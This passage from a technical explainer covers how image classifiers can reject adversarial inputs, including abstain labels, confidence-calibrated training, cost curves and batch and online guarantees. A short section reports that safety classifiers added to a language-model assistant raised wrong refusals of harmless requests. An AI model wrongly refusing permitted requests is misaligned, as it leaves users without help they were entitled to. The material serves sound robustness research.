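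This does not make Tramèr's classifier practical, because a mitigator may also flag an input instead of answering it. Converting a detector into a mitigator is trivial, since the mitigator can repeat the model's answer and pass on the detector's alarm. The equivalence is therefore between two systems that can both reject inputs, and it does not cover recovering the right label when rejection is not allowed.

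For tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, Gluch and Goldwasser find that it can be possible to answer an adversarial input correctly but not to detect it efficiently. Two correct answers may differ, so disagreement no longer implies an error. They construct a task in which every valid answer is a new, harder question. An attacker can feed a model's answers back to it until one is a question the model cannot answer. Encryption hides how hard the question is, so no efficient detector can tell it from an ordinary one. A mitigator can still answer it correctly, using far fewer new examples than the original training required.

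On this task, it is possible to give a good answer but not to detect the attack, the reverse of the spell checker example. The proof relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions and a task designed for the proof, so it shows that such cases can exist but not that they are common among real generative models.

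## How can one system both classify and reject?

To build a system that both classifies and rejects, designers can put a detector in front of a finished classifier, train one network with "reject" as an extra label, or train a network to give low-confidence answers on altered inputs and then reject every low-confidence answer. These designs reward different behaviour in training, so they reject different inputs. Some reject barely altered images that they could have classified.

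### A detector in front of a classifier

The simplest way to combine a detector with a classifier is to leave the classifier unchanged and have the detector screen each input first. The classifier then labels whatever passes. Developers train the classifier to label images and the detector to separate attacked images from clean ones, but they do not optimise the system as a whole. The detector may therefore flag attacked images that the classifier would have labelled correctly and miss ones that fool it.

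This design preserves the classifier's accuracy on every clean image that passes. Vashagh and Razavi-Far get the same benefit by running their verifier beside the classifier. The verifier, which they trained to resist attacks, labelled only 85.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.4% for the ordinary classifier. Because the system outputs the classifier's label, the verifier's lower accuracy affects users only through false alarms on about 5.5% of clean images.

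### "Reject" as an extra label

Laidlaw and Feizi train one network to do both jobs. For CIFAR-10 it has eleven outputs, one for each class and one for "abstain". Natural error is the share of clean images that the network mislabels or rejects. Adversarial error is the share of images for which some allowed perturbation gets a wrong label accepted. The aim is to minimise

natural error + λ × adversarial error,

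where a larger λ makes the network more cautious. Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss for clean images. For attacked ones, one version of the loss is

−log(p_y + p_a),

where *p_y* is the probability of the correct label and *p_a* the probability of "abstain". Suppose an attacked picture of a cat gets 10% for "cat", 85% for "abstain" and 5% for "dog". The loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05. Ordinary adversarial training would give a loss of 2.3 and push the network to answer "cat". The training attack changes as well, because it now has to make a wrong class beat both the right class and "abstain".

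They compared this with an adversarially trained classifier that rejects every input within a distance γ of its decision boundary. Let *F*(*r*) be the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels or that lie within *r* of the boundary. The natural error is then *F*(γ), and the adversarial error is at most *F*(ε − γ), because an attack has to push the input γ past the boundary before the system accepts the wrong label. Raising γ therefore increases the natural error and lowers the bound on the adversarial error.

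These are results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The networks with an extra label used a second version of the loss, which multiplies −log *p_y* by −log *p_a*:

| System | Clean, correct | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Rejects within 4/255 of the boundary | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Extra label, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
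| Rejects within 8/255 of the boundary | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| Extra label, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

The extra label gives slightly better results than the boundary method for a similar number of rejections. Its advantage may be larger than this, since the networks with the extra label had to withstand six attacks and the boundary method only one. These networks also need only a single pass per image, while the boundary method has to run a small attack on every image.

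Both methods reject many clean images. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a rejection is compared with an error, and Laidlaw and Feizi's measure treats them as equally harmful. By that measure, when there are no attacks, the network with λ = 1/2 does worse than the one without rejection, with 35.6 failures per 100 images compared with 22.9. If a rejection is only a tenth as harmful as an error, the same network does as much harm as 4.7 errors per 100 images and is much better than the one without rejection.

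### Less confidence further from the data

Ordinary adversarial training asks for full confidence in the right label everywhere within the budget and asks for nothing beyond it. The network tends to stay confident outside the budget, where its answers may be wrong. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, instead train the network to lose confidence as the perturbation grows. For an attacked image at distance *r* from the original, the target is a mixture:

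w × (all probability on the correct label) + (1 − w) × (equal probability for every class), where w = (1 − r/ε)¹⁰.

With ten classes, the target for the correct label is 100% on the clean image, 41% at a tenth of the budget and barely above 10% at half the budget. The training attack searches for the perturbation that makes the network most confident in a wrong label. Half of each batch is clean, so that the network still learns to label ordinary images.

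After training, the system rejects any image whose highest probability is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues choose the threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of the clean images it would have labelled correctly. They trained only on l-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.03, a little under 8/255, and tested on others too. These are the CIFAR-10 error rates after rejection, with the same kind of threshold for both networks:

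| Attack | Adversarial training | Falling confidence |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| l-infinity, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| l2, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| l1, 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% |

The new training did not help against the attack used during training, or against one twice as large. It helped a lot against attacks whose size was measured by other distances, though more than half of those still succeeded. It also reduced accuracy on clean images less than adversarial training did. Without rejection, the network mislabelled 10.1% of clean images, compared with 16.6% for the adversarially trained network and 8.3% for an ordinary one.

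These error rates depend heavily on the effort put into the attack. On photographs of street numbers, the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, while the worst case over seven attacks with 84 restarts was 39.1%. Chen and colleagues later used stronger attacks at almost the same budget and reached 54.7%. They count rejected clean images as errors, which may account for about five percentage points of the increase.

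### Why should small changes cost more to reject?

The network that rejected barely altered digits in Chen and colleagues' MNIST test had been trained to become less confident as the alteration grew. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way failed on 72.3% of test images when rejecting an altered image did not count as a failure. It failed on all of them when rejecting a change of up to a twentieth of the 8/255 budget, which is less than half a brightness step, counted as a failure. This is unsurprising, because the network is trained to have low confidence already at a tenth of the budget.

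The penalty for rejecting an image should be larger when the image is only slightly altered, because such an image is usually still easy to classify and rejecting it throws away a correct answer. A heavily altered image may be impossible to classify correctly, so rejecting it may be the best available response.

Chen and colleagues express this with a cost that falls as the perturbation grows. One version is

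cost of rejecting a change of size r = (1 − r/ε)^t.

With a budget of 8/255 and *t* = 2, the penalty for rejecting a clean image is 1, the same as for a wrong label. The penalty falls to 0.77 for rejecting an image changed by one brightness step, 0.25 for four steps and zero for eight. With *t* = 4, it falls faster, to 0.59 at one step and 0.06 at four.

The total robust loss is the average, over the test set, of the loss from the worst outcome an attacker can cause for each image. That outcome is either an accepted wrong label, which counts as a loss of 1, or a rejection caused by the smallest change to the image that triggers a rejection.

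Because applications have different costs, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a whole curve. Let *s*(α) be the share of images on which the system fails if rejecting any change up to αε counts as a failure. The curve starts at the error rate for robust accuracy with detection (α = 0) and ends at the one for ordinary robust accuracy (α = 1). The total robust loss is a weighted average of the curve:

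L = ∫₀¹ s(α) · t(1 − α)^(t−1) dα.

For *t* = 1 it is the plain average. A tester can therefore measure the curve once, and each user can work out the loss for their own costs. These are the total losses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| System | Rejecting altered images is free | Rejecting up to 0.05ε costs 1 | Falling cost, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, rejects low confidence | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
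| Falling confidence | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Adversarial training, rejects near the boundary | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 |

Rejecting inputs near the boundary is best here under all three costs, but on MNIST with *t* = 2 it had a loss of 0.133, compared with 0.097 for rejecting low-confidence inputs. Altered digits are fairly easy to classify, so many of the rejections near the boundary were unnecessary.

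The size of the change is known only in testing. A deployed system doesn't have the original image, so it can't determine the penalty for rejecting a particular input. Pixel distance is also an imperfect measure of how much an honest user would mind a rejection, since this scheme would assign a low penalty to rejecting a tilted photograph.

### Training the evidence behind an answer

A reject option based on uncertainty works only if wrong answers look more uncertain than right ones. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that adversarial training can improve accuracy while making this separation worse. They propose evidential adversarial training, in which the network outputs an amount of evidence *e*, zero or more, for each class. The probability of class *c* is

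(e_c + 1) ÷ (the sum of e + 1 over all classes).

With ten classes and no evidence, the system gives each class a probability of 10%. With 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for the other classes, it gives "cat" 91%. The system rejects an image when the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread across the classes, is too high.

The training objective is

loss on the clean image + β × (difference between clean and attacked evidence),

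where the difference compares the logarithms of *e* + 1. A standard training attack looks for a wrong label. This one attacks the uncertainty estimate itself, by looking for the perturbation that distorts the evidence most, whether or not the label changes.

Sournac and colleagues summarise rejection with a selective error, which is the share of all images that the system accepts and mislabels, averaged over every possible rejection rate. Lower is better. These CIFAR-10 figures average clean images and images attacked by AutoAttack at 8/255, over four kinds of augmentation:

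| Training | Accuracy | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 68.1% | 7.9% |
| IKL-AT, a 2024 method | 69.9% | 8.0% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 70.3% | 7.7% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 71.8% | 6.5% |

The evidential network's accuracy gain is mostly on clean images. With basic augmentation, it labelled 88.2% of them correctly, compared with 85.0% for IKL-AT. Under attack, it was slightly less accurate than IKL-AT, at 55.4% compared with 56.2%.

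A system with a selective error of 7% or 8% may be able to answer only a small share of inputs safely. To keep the error rate at 5% under attack, TRADES with weight perturbation could answer only 26% of images, IKL-AT 23% and another recent method 18%. Sournac and colleagues report substantially higher coverage for their own method.

The attack on the evidence doesn't seem to produce the gain. In tests with AugMix, replacing it with an ordinary attack on the label lowered selective error slightly, from 6.7% to 6.4%, at nearly the same accuracy. Weight perturbation, an existing technique that also moves the network's weights in a harmful direction during training, mattered much more. Without it, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 68.5% and selective error rose to 8.2%. With the same augmentation, plain adversarial training had 67.8% accuracy and 7.9% selective error.

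The test attacks may also make the rejection rule look more effective than it is. AutoAttack and projected gradient descent are designed to cause a wrong label, but not to keep the entropy low enough for the system to accept it. And because AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, the tests may have compared correct answers on clean images with wrong answers on attacked ones, which would be easy to tell apart. The results are consistent with this. With Cutout, IKL-AT's selective error on attacked images was 12.1% under AutoAttack and 14.1% under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, although AutoAttack generally causes more wrong labels. An attacker who also tried to lower the entropy could probably get more errors accepted.

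### Guarantees against any input

The methods so far assume that an attacker starts from a normal image and changes it within some limit. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the attacker submit anything at all. No classifier can be right about every possible input, so the system has to be able to reject. Judging inputs one at a time isn't enough either, because an attacker who finds a single accepted error can submit it thousands of times. Their system therefore looks at a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding what to reject:

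1. Train a classifier *h* on *n* labelled examples.
2. Let the attacker, who knows *h* and the method, choose *n* test inputs.
3. Search for another classifier that agrees with *h* on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
4. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until no such classifier remains.

The search works because the true rule is one of the candidates. If *h* were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the true rule would agree with *h* on nearly all the training examples and disagree on those inputs, so the search would continue.

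The guarantee limits both the share of test inputs that the system accepts and mislabels and the share of normal inputs that it rejects. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, each is at most about √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane, *d* is 3, so 30,000 examples would give a limit of about 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the square root. When test inputs come from the same source as the training data, the error can fall much faster, in proportion to *d*/*n*.

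The guarantee assumes that the correct labelling rule stays the same after training and that some classifier in the family matches it perfectly. If the best classifier is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee fewer errors and rejections than about √η, or 10% when η is 1%. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many of the attacker's own inputs the system rejects. For large neural networks, the bound is too weak to use. Even if a network with 36 million weights had a VC dimension of only 36 million, a 1% guarantee would require about 360 billion examples.

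### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many services can't wait to collect a batch of inputs before responding. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) describes a model for this case, which Surbhi Goel and three colleagues introduced in 2023. Genuine inputs come from one fixed source, but an attacker can insert any number of others. The system labels or rejects each input, then learns its true label, but never learns whether the attacker inserted it. Every wrong label counts as an error, while a rejection counts as one only if the input was genuine.

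The possible guarantees depend on whether the system knows the distribution of genuine inputs. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that the difference is unavoidable. The last column of this table leaves out constants and smaller factors:

| Setting | Errors after T inputs grow like | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution known, VC dimension 1 | log T | 14 |
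| Distribution unknown, VC dimension 1 | √T | 1,000 |
| Distribution unknown, straight lines in a plane | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

The first two rows are upper bounds from the earlier work. Edelman and Goel added the third and proved that, for some families of VC dimension 1, no system can improve on the second bound. Their proof divides the sequence into about √*T* blocks. Genuine inputs fill only one block, and the system cannot tell which. Each time the system rejects an input, there is about a 1/√*T* chance that the input is genuine, and each time it answers, there is a similar chance that the answer is wrong. Over *T* inputs, the errors add up to about √*T* whatever the system does.

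These results need correct labels for every input, including the rejected ones, and few real services could supply them. The "known distribution" case also assumes that the system can calculate any property of that distribution exactly. Heinzler corrected inaccuracies in the original proofs and allowed for labels that are sometimes wrong at random, but only for classifiers that compare one number with a threshold.

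### Refusal in language-model assistants

Developers of language-model assistants combine several of these designs. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, much like a network with an extra "abstain" label, and add one classifier to screen the user's input and another to screen the model's output. Unlike an image system, the output classifier can judge whether the answer itself is harmful without working out how someone disguised the request. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding input and output classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the assistant by 23.7%. If nearly all of that traffic was harmless, the system would wrongly refuse about 3,800 more requests per million.

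### Two systems with the same score

Consider two fictitious systems, A and B, each tested on 1,000 images with a budget of 8/255:

| Images on which | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| the system accepts a wrong label, with or without an attack | 280 | 280 |
| the system rejects the clean version | 20 | 20 |
| the system gives the right label under every attack | 600 | 100 |
| an attack can force a rejection but not a wrong label | 100 | 600 |

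Systems A and B both have a robust accuracy with detection of 70%, and both reject 2% of clean images. But an attacker can make A reject 120 images and B reject 620, not counting the 280 that the attacker could get each system to mislabel. Ordinary robust accuracy, which counts every rejection as a failure, is 60% for A and 10% for B.

Suppose also that an attacker must change the brightness by six steps to force a rejection from A, but by only one step for B. If the loss for a forced rejection falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the required change grows from zero to the full budget, each forced rejection adds a loss of 0.25 for A and 0.875 for B. The total robust loss is (300 + 100 × 0.25)/1,000 = 0.325 for A and (300 + 600 × 0.875)/1,000 = 0.825 for B.

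How much this matters depends on how much a rejection harms the user, as in Chow's rule. If a bank loses $200 on a misread cheque and $2 on a manual check, an attacker who does the most damage possible on all 1,000 images costs it $56,240 with A and $57,240 with B, a difference of less than 2%. For a car on a motorway, a needless stop might be half as harmful as a misread sign. The same attacker would then do as much harm as 340 misread signs with A and 590 with B.
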